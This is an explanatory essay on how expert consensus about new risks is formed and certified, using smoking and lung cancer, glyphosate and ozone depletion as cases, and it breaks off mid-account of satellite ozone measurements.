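# How expert consensus on a new risk is built and certified

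## What expert consensus is and what it means to certify it

Expert consensus on a risk is broad agreement, among the people competent to judge, about whether something can cause harm and how much harm to expect. Governments, courts and the public rely on it because few of them can weigh the underlying studies themselves. Agreement about an old danger is already in the textbooks, but with a new one somebody has to find out whether experts agree, often while the evidence is still coming in. Governments and scientific bodies have developed several procedures for doing that. Committees rule on whether something causes harm, standing panels review the literature every few years and publish summaries that governments have approved, and researchers question experts one by one and collect their probability estimates.

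Much of this work is called assessment, an organised review in which experts judge what the existing evidence shows, usually because decision-makers asked them to. An assessment produces no new measurements. Certification is the public act by which a recognised body declares a finding established enough for others to rely on. Universities do something similar for people when they grant tenure. The Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an excerpt from her 2019 book, describes tenure as the academic version of licensing, in which colleagues examine a scholar's work and decide whether that person counts as an expert.

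A field can produce studies by the thousand and still have no procedure for settling what they jointly support. Rishi Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, separates generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus on it. He argued that artificial intelligence lacked any established way of forming a consensus on policy, although NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, had received more than 25,000 submissions that year. He classed the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as synthesis. (He was writing before the United Nations set up its own panel on AI.)

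Arguments about consensus often confuse three questions: whether the experts agree, whether their agreement is good evidence, and whether anyone else will accept it as a basis for action. Answering yes to one does not settle the others, because experts may agree and still be wrong, and governments may ignore them even when they are right.

### Whether the experts agree

Unanimity would be too strict a test for consensus. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller gives the example of HIV. A few scientists deny that it causes AIDS, but research, treatment and prevention all proceed on the basis that it does, and it would be odd to say that no consensus exists. Unanimity is also unlikely in a large group. If 100 experts each independently have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6%, while the chance that more than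 90 do is about 97%. Another philosopher, Aviezer Tucker, requires complete agreement, but by that definition hardly any large field would ever have reached a consensus.

Miller also treats consensus as something a group does together, so counting private beliefs would not capture it. Members let a claim stand as the group's position, reason from it and defend it in public, and a member can do all this while privately unsure. Eighteenth-century scientists who believed in caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, could still do research with others who used it only as a convenient device. Because private beliefs can differ from the joint position, a panel can also hide a dispute, as leading American geneticists did in a 1956 report on atomic radiation.

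People can agree on wording while disagreeing about what it means. The consensus document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo left terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to different readings, which allowed parties who disagreed to act as if they agreed. Anyone counting expert opinions on a question should therefore first check that the experts all understand the question in the same way.

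### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose view Miller discusses, argues that someone who cannot check the experts' work should give weight to a second expert's agreement only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. If a thousand followers repeat whatever their guru tells them, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

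The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the favourable case in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question and an odd number *n* of judges who decide by majority. Each judge is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then

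$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

and it climbs towards 1 as *n* grows. With eleven judges, each right 60% of the time, a correct majority needs at least six correct votes, and the terms for six to eleven votes add up to 75.3%. With 101 judges the figure is about 98%. No judge has improved. Their mistakes fall in different places, and the majority outvotes them.

Experts judging the same question tend to make similar mistakes because they usually share evidence, concepts and methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains how such common causes correlate their errors even if they never speak to each other and vote in secret. In one classical model, the others copy an opinion leader some of the time. Suppose the judges share a similar source, such as an influential dataset, that supports the right answer 60% of the time. Each judge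 has an even chance of following it, and otherwise makes an independent judgment that is right 60% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority loses most of its advantage over a single judge.

| Number of judges | Majority right, independent judges | Majority right, shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |

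With 101 judges, the majority is almost always right when the dataset is right and almost always wrong when the dataset is wrong, so a group with a hundred extra experts is only about as accurate as one expert. Shared training or a shared funder would have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that more realistic versions of the theorem also imply that a very large group is only as reliable as the facts and influences its members have in common.

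Experts can also make the same error without a common cause. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Miller finds several separate reasons why the mistake lasted, so a search for one bias common to all the doctors would have found nothing. In 1954 a prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers. Accepted physiology suggested that no bacterium could live in such an acidic place. Drug companies had patented antacids to sell that patients would take for years, whereas a course of antibiotics would cure them. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and he and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

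Discussion makes experts' errors more alike, but it also gives each expert more evidence, so keeping them apart is only a partial remedy. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, a later review of the field, reports conflicting psychological findings, with open discussion leading groups to the truth in some studies and pushing them to extremes in others. The designers of expert procedures are divided accordingly. Some have their experts discuss the question together, while others poll them separately.

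Miller proposes asking what best explains the agreement. The explanation might be luck, a shared bias, or a motive such as protecting the profession's standing. He argues that knowledge becomes the best explanation when the experts share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, when different kinds of evidence all seem to support the claim, and when the people who agree are socially diverse. These conditions are all matters of degree.

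He defends the demand for diversity with a thought experiment in which experts agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population studies find no significant correlation, and chemical studies suggest that smoke loses some of its carcinogenic effect in open air. Then it emerges that tobacco companies funded every study, directly or indirectly. The data have not changed, but the funding now explains the agreement at least as well as the truth of the claim would. Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, replies that diversity is only a means to good assessment, and that stricter methods of weighing evidence could achieve the same end without it. He may be right in principle, but outsiders usually cannot audit those methods, whereas they can often find out who funded the studies.

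Oreskes reaches a similar conclusion from the history of science. She bases trust in science on scientists' sustained engagement with the world they study and their collective scrutiny of each other's claims. That scrutiny includes peer review, arguments at conferences, and the long period afterwards in which other researchers try to build on a result and sometimes fail. It is valuable because it keeps any one person's preferences from controlling the outcome. In an interview with Jill Radsken, in *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, she added that people should trust the process rather than the individual scientist, who may be as fallible as any plumber.

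Scrutiny can be superficial, however. Helen Longino, a philosopher with a related theory, calls for public venues for criticism, responsiveness to it, shared standards and a fair hearing for anyone with relevant expertise. Goldman objected that, on a loose reading, creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals would meet these conditions. This objection is a good reason to remember the other half of Oreskes's account, the contact with evidence.

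### Why others accept a finding, or ignore it

Certifying a consensus adds no data. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, whose doubts Miller summarises, thinks organised consensus-building helps legitimise and spread information but doesn't speed up discovery or guarantee that the conclusions are correct. Even on her view it is useful, because a finding has no effect if nobody accepts it.

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) sets out the usual scheme for judging whether an assessment will influence decisions. An assessment is credible if people see its information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is relevant, or "salient" in the paper's terms, if it bears on a choice somebody is facing at the time. It is legitimate if people see the process behind it as fair and attentive to their interests. All three are judgments by an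 audience, so officials in the capital may find a state geological survey credible when the farmers whose wells it describes do not. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) brought the scheme to a wider readership, and *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* later applied it to health advice.

An assessment that seriously lacks any one quality can fail even if it has plenty of the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions of little interest to its main intended readers, the governments party to the Convention on Biological Diversity, and they largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, put credibility first in its early years. Participants from developing countries then began to ask why so few of their scientists were taking part.

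Credibility, relevance and fairness can conflict. If officials help to set the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but critics may suspect that politics shaped the science. Shutting officials out protects credibility but makes the work less relevant. Excluding sceptics and outsiders to protect credibility makes the process look unfair. Cash and colleagues found no formula for balancing these qualities, though a balance was reached in some of their cases. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose the questions that a model of the local aquifer had to answer, and federal scientists built the model under peer review. A local water manager and a farm adviser carried messages between the two groups.

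The same dispute arose in the negotiations over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have some part in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

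### What makes a risk new

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and its risk is how likely and how large that harm is in given conditions. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how often such tanks leak and how many people live downwind. Experts can therefore agree on a hazard long before they agree on the risk.

For familiar dangers, the step from hazard to risk is mostly counting. An insurer prices car insurance from records of past accidents. A novel risk has few past cases or none, experts dispute how it would cause harm, and decisions are due before the data arrive. Each of these makes a trustworthy consensus harder to reach. With few cases, everyone relies on the same limited evidence (as in the right-hand column of the table), and the experts have no record of successful predictions on the subject. If they dispute the mechanism, they may also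 disagree about what would count as evidence. The deadline creates a conflict between relevance and credibility, because a careful answer may come too late to use, while an early one may become a consensus that courts and ministries defer to before there is enough evidence to justify it.

New risks that end in a certified finding tend to follow a similar route. A few researchers give a warning on their own authority, usually based on one line of evidence. Critics respond, other groups collect data, and soon there are rival reviews with different conclusions. This can happen without any dishonesty because, as Miller points out, several respectable methods of combining mixed evidence can give different results from the same studies. A government or an international organisation then asks for a single assessment and chooses the assessors with some care. If they can agree, a recognised body publishes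 the finding, with its uncertainties, as fit to rely on. In an emergency, the whole process may take only weeks.

Later assessments revise the finding as evidence accumulates. The IPCC, which the United Nations established in 1988, has completed six assessment cycles, each taking six to seven years.

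## Weighing evidence into a verdict on cause, as with smoking and cancer

The simplest finding a recognised body can certify about a new danger is that one thing causes another. For health risks, it usually has to decide without the experiment that would settle the question, because researchers may not assign people to smoke for thirty years to see how many develop cancer. A committee has to work from several kinds of study, each with a known weakness, and judge whether those weaknesses could together have produced a false result. British and American committees did this for cigarettes between 1959 and 1964, and cancer agencies still use a method developed from theirs.

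### The studies of the 1950s

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained some of the rise, but recorded deaths increased as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals. Suspicion fell on polluted air and tobacco. The cancer researcher Ernest Kennaway had already pointed to cigarettes. According to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the period, his work carried little weight because it rested on statistical correlation, which few people then accepted as an explanation.

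The physician Richard Doll and the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill reported the first large British inquiry into smoking and lung cancer in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). They ran a case-control study, which compares the past of people who already have a disease with that of people who do not. Twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients, and hospital social workers interviewed 709 people with lung cancer. For each one, the interviewer also questioned a patient without cancer who was of the same sex and age group and usually in the same hospital.

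Anyone who had ever smoked a cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker. By that measure, 647 of the 649 men with lung cancer were smokers, as were 622 of the 649 men without it. That left 2 non-smokers with cancer and 27 without, so a smoker's odds of being in the cancer group were about 14 times a non-smoker's. This figure is rough because it depends on just two men. Among the smokers, the men with cancer also tended to smoke more, with 26% having smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others.

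Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had published similar results from American hospitals a few months earlier. Only 1.3% of their 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 14.6% of comparable patients. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) counts five such studies within nine months.

Interviewers in a study like this might press the cancer patients harder about their smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this bias because their interviewers had questioned 209 patients who they believed had lung cancer but who turned out not to have it. Those patients' smoking histories resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer and were quite unlike those of the patients who had it. Doll and Hill also rejected the idea that the disease led people to smoke, because the smoking had always come first, and they could think of no common cause that would produce both. They concluded that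 smoking was an important factor in producing lung cancer, although they also reported a conflicting result that they did not explain, which was that patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who didn't.

A case-control study depends on patients' memories and on a good choice of comparison group. A cohort study avoids both problems by first asking people about their habits and then tracking their health. In 1951 Doll and Hill's team posted a questionnaire to 59,600 British doctors, and 34,439 men returned complete smoking histories, according to *Tobacco smoking and the risk of Parkinson disease*, a 65-year follow-up of the same men. Within a few years, the age-adjusted annual death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn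 followed about 188,000 men for the American Cancer Society and found that smokers died of lung cancer at 10.7 times the rate of non-smokers. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (2014) uses this figure as its test case.

### Fisher's objection and Cornfield's answer

Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, accepted that smoking was associated with cancer but rejected the conclusion that it was the cause. He smoked a pipe and advised the tobacco industry, which was by then paying for a campaign to cast doubt on the evidence. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher granted that Hill's evidence had made a good case for investigating further, but he complained that the later work mostly repeated observations of the same kind. This is a serious complaint because twenty studies with the same flaw, like Condorcet's judges when they share a source, do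 not provide twenty independent pieces of evidence.

He suggested that the flaw was genetic, with smoking and lung cancer "both influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype". He could point to identical twins, whose smoking habits were more alike than those of fraternal twins. In his letters to the *British Medical Journal*, *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), he warned against using modern publicity to frighten people about a cause that might be imaginary.

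The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered in 1959 by working out how strong the hidden gene would have to be. Suppose that smoking does no harm at all, and that a gene multiplies its carriers' risk of lung cancer by *r*. A share *p₁* of smokers carries the gene, and a smaller share *p₀* of non-smokers. The smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is then

$$R = \frac{1 + p_1(r-1)}{1 + p_0(r-1)}$$

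As the gene's effect on risk, *r*, grows, the 1s at the front matter less and less, and *R* rises towards *p₁/p₀* but never exceeds it. So if smokers have nine times the risk, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. *R* can't exceed *r* either, so the gene must also multiply the risk at least ninefold.

Even a gene that met both minimums would produce too small a ratio. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carried it, and it multiplied the risk by nine, the formula would give a ratio of only 4.6. If it multiplied the risk a hundredfold, the ratio would still be only 8.3. Cornfield and his colleagues thought such a gene implausible and added that "no such agent has been found or suggested" (quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis*, 2021).

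*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) tightens the argument by considering both requirements together. If the hidden factor is equally strong in its link to smoking and its link to cancer, each link must have a strength of at least

$$R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

which comes to about 21 for an observed ratio of 10.73. A factor with a strength of 10.73 on both counts would still leave smoking nearly doubling the risk.

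Geneticists have since found roughly what Fisher predicted. Variants on chromosome 15 influence how people smoke and also affect lung cancer directly, as *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) recounts. Among people who smoke the same amount, two copies of the variant raise the odds of lung cancer by a factor of 1.7 compared with none (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.2). That effect is far too weak to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) revisits 122 matched pairs, each a smoker and a non-smoker, in which exactly one of the two died of lung cancer. In 110 pairs, it was the smoker. The usual way to test whether a hidden gene could explain such data is to assume the worst case, in which everyone who died carried the gene and nobody else did. That test is too favorable to Fisher's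 theory, because the real variant shifts the odds only modestly.

Cornfield's argument needs a large ratio. For coronary heart disease, Hammond and Horn found a ratio of only 1.7, and a 1959 survey found bad temper 2.6 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* uses these two figures to show how weak the argument is when the ratio is small, since they leave open the possibility that bad-tempered people both smoke more and have more heart attacks. The inequality also deals only with hidden common causes, not with faulty memories or badly chosen controls.

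### The committees of 1962 and 1964

In April 1959, the Royal College of Physicians of London asked a committee to review the evidence on smoking, and it published the committee's report early in 1962. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health* (1964) reprints the report's main conclusions. The committee concluded that cigarette smoking "is a cause of lung cancer and bronchitis" and, with less confidence, that it "probably contributes" to coronary heart disease.

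In 1957 the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading public health official, said that the evidence increasingly pointed to heavy smoking as one cause of lung cancer. He repeated this view in 1959. The statements came from inside the Public Health Service and did not end the argument. In June 1961 four health organisations, including the American Cancer Society, asked President Kennedy for a national commission. A year later Luther Terry, the new Surgeon General, announced an expert committee.

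Terry chose the committee's members in a way that made it hard to call them partisan. In July 1962 he met medical societies, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, and the participants drew up a list of more than 150 scientists and physicians. Any organisation could strike out any name without giving a reason, and they took particular care to remove people who had taken a public position on smoking. Donald Shopland, who worked on the committee's staff, told the Cancer History Project that two industry representatives had also helped set the selection criteria. Terry picked ten men from the remaining names.

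| Member | Field |
|---|---|
| Stanhope Bayne-Jones | Causes of disease in populations |
| Walter J. Burdette | Surgery, genetics |
| William G. Cochran | Statistics |
| Emmanuel Farber | Pathology |
| Louis F. Fieser | Chemistry of cancer-causing hydrocarbons |
| Jacob Furth | Cancer biology |
| John B. Hickam | Internal medicine, heart and lung physiology |
| Charles LeMaistre | Lung disease, preventive medicine |
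| Leonard M. Schuman | Epidemiology |
| Maurice H. Seevers | Pharmacology of habit-forming drugs |

Five of the committee's members smoked and five did not, according to PBS's *This surgeon general's famous report alerted Americans to the deadly dangers*. Excluding anyone who had taken a public position on the question kept out the people who knew the studies best, but the committee could still consult them. In its acknowledgements, it thanked Doll, Cornfield and Hammond, along with the statistician Joseph Berkson, a well-known critic of the studies, and the scientific director of the tobacco industry's own research committee.

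The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* credits the committee with reviewing more than 7,000 articles. That number seems to combine two sources. Members had a monograph summarising more than 6,000 articles published up to about 1959, and librarians supplied a bibliography of some 1,100 later titles. It is safer to treat the total as the size of the literature than as the number of papers the ten members read. Subcommittees drafted the first conclusions, and the full committee debated them in nine sessions of two to four days each between November 1962 and December 1963. The committee's job was to assess the hazard, because Terry and the organisations had agreed to leave recommendations for action to a second phase, which would need other kinds of expertise.

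The committee had three kinds of evidence. Tobacco tar caused skin cancer in mice and rabbits, but nobody had produced lung cancer in an animal with tobacco smoke, except possibly in dogs. Autopsies found abnormal cells in smokers' airways, and more of them in heavier smokers, but such cells are not yet cancer. Population studies linked smoking to deaths but could not exclude every hidden cause. Because these weaknesses differ, it is hard to think of one mistake that would produce all three results.

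The U.S. Public Health Service volume states that statistics alone could not prove cause and that the decision was "a matter of judgment". To guide that judgment, the members used five criteria, none sufficient by itself.

The committee first considered consistency. The 29 case-control studies contained only one discordant result, which concerned women, and all seven cohort studies found the association. The size of the association varied a good deal. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a later historical study, gives odds ratios from 0.8 to 35.4 for the individual case-control studies, with a combined figure of 5.4. The committee dismissed two studies that had found no excess deaths among tobacco company employees, because they compared employees, who have to be fit enough to work, with the general population.

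To judge how strongly smoking was associated with lung cancer, the committee pooled the seven cohorts, which had enrolled 1,123,000 men. If cigarette smokers had died of lung cancer at the non-smokers' rate, about 170 of them would have died of it, but 1,833 did, or 10.8 times as many. The committee estimated that the average smoker's risk was nine to ten times a non-smoker's, and a heavy smoker's was twenty times or more.

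The committee had the most trouble with specificity. Critics pointed out that smoking was associated with many diseases, and argued that if it seemed to cause so many, it was probably not a particular cause of any. The committee answered that smoke contains many substances which could do different kinds of harm, and that about 90% of lung cancer in men was associated with cigarettes. This defence is fair, but it comes close to implying that specificity was a poor criterion. Timing was easier to establish, since people took up smoking decades before they fell ill and nobody had evidence that the cancers had begun first.

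The members spent longest on coherence, or whether a causal link fit the other known facts about the disease. American consumption had risen from 138 cigarettes per person in 1910 to 3,986 in 1961, and lung cancer deaths from under 3,000 in 1930 to 41,000 in 1962. Men had taken up cigarettes earlier than women and had far more lung cancer. People who quit lowered their risk. City dwellers had more lung cancer than country people who smoked the same amount. The committee accepted that other factors contributed to that difference, but thought smoking mattered much more.

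Fisher's genetic explanation also fared poorly on this test. It could explain the rise in deaths only if genes in many nations had changed together within a few decades, which the committee called "almost inconceivable". It would also need a second gene to account for people who smoke and then stop. The committee conceded that people who manage to stop may differ genetically from those who continue. Nobody had recorded well enough which of the twins got cancer.

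The committee concluded that cigarette smoking "is causally related to lung cancer in men", with an effect far greater than that of any other factor. For women, it said only that the thinner data pointed in the same direction. CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health* now summarises the finding on women as "a probable cause", which is firmer than the original. The committee also named smoking as the most important cause of chronic bronchitis in the United States. For emphysema and bladder cancer, it found an association but not enough evidence of cause. On coronary disease, where Cornfield's argument is weak, it considered causation unproven but thought it more prudent to assume a causal link than to wait for certainty. The members kept this judgment about how to act under doubt separate from what they considered established.

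The Surgeon General's 1964 advisory committee was wrong on one question, whether smoking is an addiction. It called smoking a habit instead, a position that a later Surgeon General reversed in 1988.

Terry released the report on Saturday 11 January 1964, partly to limit its effect on the stock market. Congress required warnings on cigarette packets the following year and voted in 1969 to ban cigarette advertising from television and radio. According to Gallup polls cited by the National Library of Medicine, the share of Americans who believed smoking causes cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968.

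### From criteria to rules

In a 1965 lecture, Hill extended the list to nine "viewpoints". He kept strength, consistency, specificity, timing and coherence, and added a biological gradient (more exposure, more disease), a plausible mechanism, evidence from experiments, and analogy with known causes. He refused to call them rules. He said none could prove a causal claim, and he did not treat any as indispensable. He warned in particular against making too much of specificity.

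Later users have often treated Hill's nine criteria as a checklist. *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* objects on philosophical grounds that no verdict follows automatically, even when an association meets every criterion. Someone still has to decide how much each one counts, and Hill supplied no weights. The paper also cites the observation that cancer researchers tend to use consistency, strength, dose response and plausibility and leave out the rest.

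The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer research body in Lyon, went further and wrote rules for weighing the evidence. It invites experts to assess one or a few agents using published studies and other publicly available data. They grade three streams of evidence separately: cancer in humans, cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanistic evidence of how the agent acts in the body. "Sufficient" human evidence means that the experts accept a causal link. "Limited" means that a causal link is credible but that they could not reasonably exclude chance, bias or a hidden common cause. These grades largely determine the group in which they classify the agent.

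| Group | Meaning | Usual grounds under the 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient human evidence, or sufficient animal evidence with strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong mechanistic evidence; at least one must involve people or human cells |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One of those three |
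| 3 | Not classifiable | Evidence too weak for the other groups |

Tobacco smoke entered the system as a carcinogen in 1986, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*.

Rules like these let an outsider see which grade produced which verdict and argue about that grade. But the resulting labels are easy to misunderstand. A group indicates only hazard, meaning how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer under some circumstances. Processed meat is in Group 1 alongside tobacco smoke because the evidence is convincing for both, although smoking kills many times more people. Someone who wants to know the risk from a particular dose has to ask another body.

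### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup and the most widely used herbicide in the world. In March 2015 seventeen experts meeting at IARC put it in Group 2A. They found limited evidence that it causes cancer in humans, based on an association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. They found sufficient evidence in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence because glyphosate appeared to damage DNA and cause oxidative stress. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that glyphosate was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

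IARC and the EPA disagree about glyphosate partly because they asked different questions. IARC's experts asked whether it can cause cancer at all, and they counted studies of farm workers with heavy exposure. In its 2016 analysis, the EPA limited its finding to doses relevant to assessing human risk, and it concentrated on people who use the product as directed or eat treated food. Both answers could be right, since IARC was judging the hazard and the EPA the risk.

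The two bodies also relied on different studies. IARC will not use a company's confidential data, whereas regulators require manufacturers to submit safety tests and rely on them heavily. In 2019 the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook, who has also testified for people suing the manufacturer, compared the studies of genetic damage that each body had tabulated. The EPA had used mainly unpublished company studies, 99% of which found no effect, while about 70% of the mainly published papers IARC used did find one. Many of the published studies tested the commercial mixtures that farmers spray, while the company tests mostly used pure glyphosate. Neither selection is obviously better. Company tests follow standard protocols and come with full data, but the company has a stake in the result. Academic papers are more independent, but journals are more likely to publish positive findings.

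The dispute over glyphosate is partly about how to interpret the animal studies, not only about hazard versus risk. Like IARC, the European Chemicals Agency classifies substances by hazard alone, yet in 2017 and again in 2022 it declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. Its experts had many of the same rodent studies as IARC but gave less weight to tumours that appeared mainly at very high doses, or at rates within the normal range for untreated animals.

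Cornfield's arithmetic helps explain why the human studies have not settled whether glyphosate causes cancer. When IARC's experts combined the available studies, people exposed to glyphosate had about 1.3 times the usual risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma. By the formula given earlier, a hidden factor could explain the whole increase if its links to glyphosate exposure and to the lymphoma each had a strength of about 1.9, compared with about 21 for smoking and lung cancer. Other pesticides or some other feature of farm life might plausibly be that strong. In 2018 a study of about 54,000 American pesticide applicators found no overall link between glyphosate and the lymphoma.

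Newer evidence has not settled the dispute over glyphosate. In June 2025 researchers at the Ramazzini Institute in Bologna reported several kinds of tumour in rats exposed to it from before birth, at doses that included the daily intake the European Union considers acceptable. Regulators have questioned the institute's tumour diagnoses in earlier studies, so the result is unlikely to persuade them by itself. Late in 2025 a toxicology journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that declared glyphosate safe. The journal's editor cited signs that employees of Monsanto, Roundup's manufacturer, had helped to write the review without acknowledgement. The retraction removes a paper that others had relied on for twenty-five years, but it does not show that glyphosate is dangerous.

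American courts then faced two conflicting certified findings. Thousands of people with cancer sued Monsanto for failing to warn them, and many relied on IARC's classification. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the company and blocked those claims, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller* (2026). The Trump administration had backed Monsanto's argument against the wishes of its allies in the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, Borst and King (2026) report in *Supreme Court Roundup ruling re-ups MAHA midterms threats*. Johnson (2026) explains in *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* that the central issue was who decides what a pesticide label says and whether federal law overrides claims under state law. The Court could settle that without deciding whether glyphosate causes cancer. But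 for a plaintiff in an American failure-to-warn case, the EPA's finding now matters more than IARC's, because the EPA approves the label.

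## Reanalysing disputed data and repeating the assessment, as with the ozone layer

The committees that judged cigarettes and glyphosate took most published measurements as given and argued over what they meant. Scientists studying the ozone layer in the mid-1980s could not take the measurements as given, because satellites and ground stations gave different rates of ozone loss. A panel of more than 100 scientists settled the dispute by reanalysing the records. By the time it reported, governments had signed a treaty requiring them to review the evidence at least every four years, which they still do.

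### Competing reviews, then a joint one

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers liked these gases for refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. They drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

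$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also survive for decades or longer, so a government that waited until instruments detected ozone loss would face further loss from gas already in the air.

In 1974 nobody had detected an ozone loss, so the national reviews that followed relied on computer models of the stratosphere. The US National Academy of Sciences roughly doubled its forecast of the eventual loss between 1976 and 1979, then cut it to a few per cent by 1984, largely because chemists had remeasured the speeds of key reactions. British government reviews were more doubtful about the need to act. People who disliked one forecast could cite another or wait for the next. The United States banned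 most CFC sprays in 1978, while the European Community adopted milder limits.

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, helps explain why the forecasts were unstable. Chemists knew of at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes in the stratosphere, but most models included no more than about 150 of them. The results also depended heavily on future CFC sales. The projected harm to health was 90% greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%.

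The models in the rival reviews all covered reactions between gases but left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which later turned out to drive the worst ozone losses. Because the models shared this gap, the reviewers could differ over the numbers and still all miss the same process.

In the mid-1980s Robert Watson of NASA organised a joint international review, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. Its sponsors included two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Its three volumes gave negotiators one account of the science in place of several. The review had no executive summary, which Watson later regretted, according to the historian Keynyn Brysse in *Neil Harris* (2009), an interview with a scientist who worked on the next review.

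### A darkening plate

Two reports in 1985 made that review out of date almost at once. British scientists announced that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply within a decade, which no model had predicted. Then an analysis of satellite data suggested that ozone was falling worldwide by about 1% a year, and by about 3% a year near an altitude of 50 kilometres. Ground stations showed a smaller global decline.

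In October 1986 NASA, two other American agencies, WMO and UNEP set up the Ozone Trends Panel, with Watson as chair, to find out which record was right. Most scientific reviews summarise published papers. According to the *Introduction* to its report, the panel instead reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data on ozone, applied a uniform error analysis to the records of how ozone varied with height, and ran new model calculations for comparison.

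The satellite, Nimbus-7, had carried two ozone instruments since October 1978. They measured the ultraviolet sunlight that the air scattered back up. Ozone absorbs shorter ultraviolet wavelengths more strongly than slightly longer ones, so a weak signal at the short wavelengths means a lot of ozone. The instruments also had to measure the incoming sunlight. The Sun was too bright to measure directly, so they used a diffuser plate, a surface that scatters sunlight into the detector.

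The calculation at each wavelength used the ratio of the two signals. Let *E* be the true brightness of the Earth, *S* that of the Sun, *k* the sensitivity of the instrument and *ρ* the share of sunlight that the plate reflects. Then

$$\frac{\text{Earth signal}}{\text{Sun signal}} = \frac{kE}{k\rho S} = \frac{E}{\rho S}$$

The design cancelled out any loss of instrument sensitivity, because *k* fell in both measurements. But only one measurement involved the plate, so *ρ* stayed in the result. Years in space darkened the plate, more at short wavelengths than at long ones. Analysts had to correct for this, but they could observe only a weakening Sun signal, which depends on both *k* and *ρ*. Because they could not tell how much of the decline came from the plate, they had to assume a figure, and the one they chose was too low.

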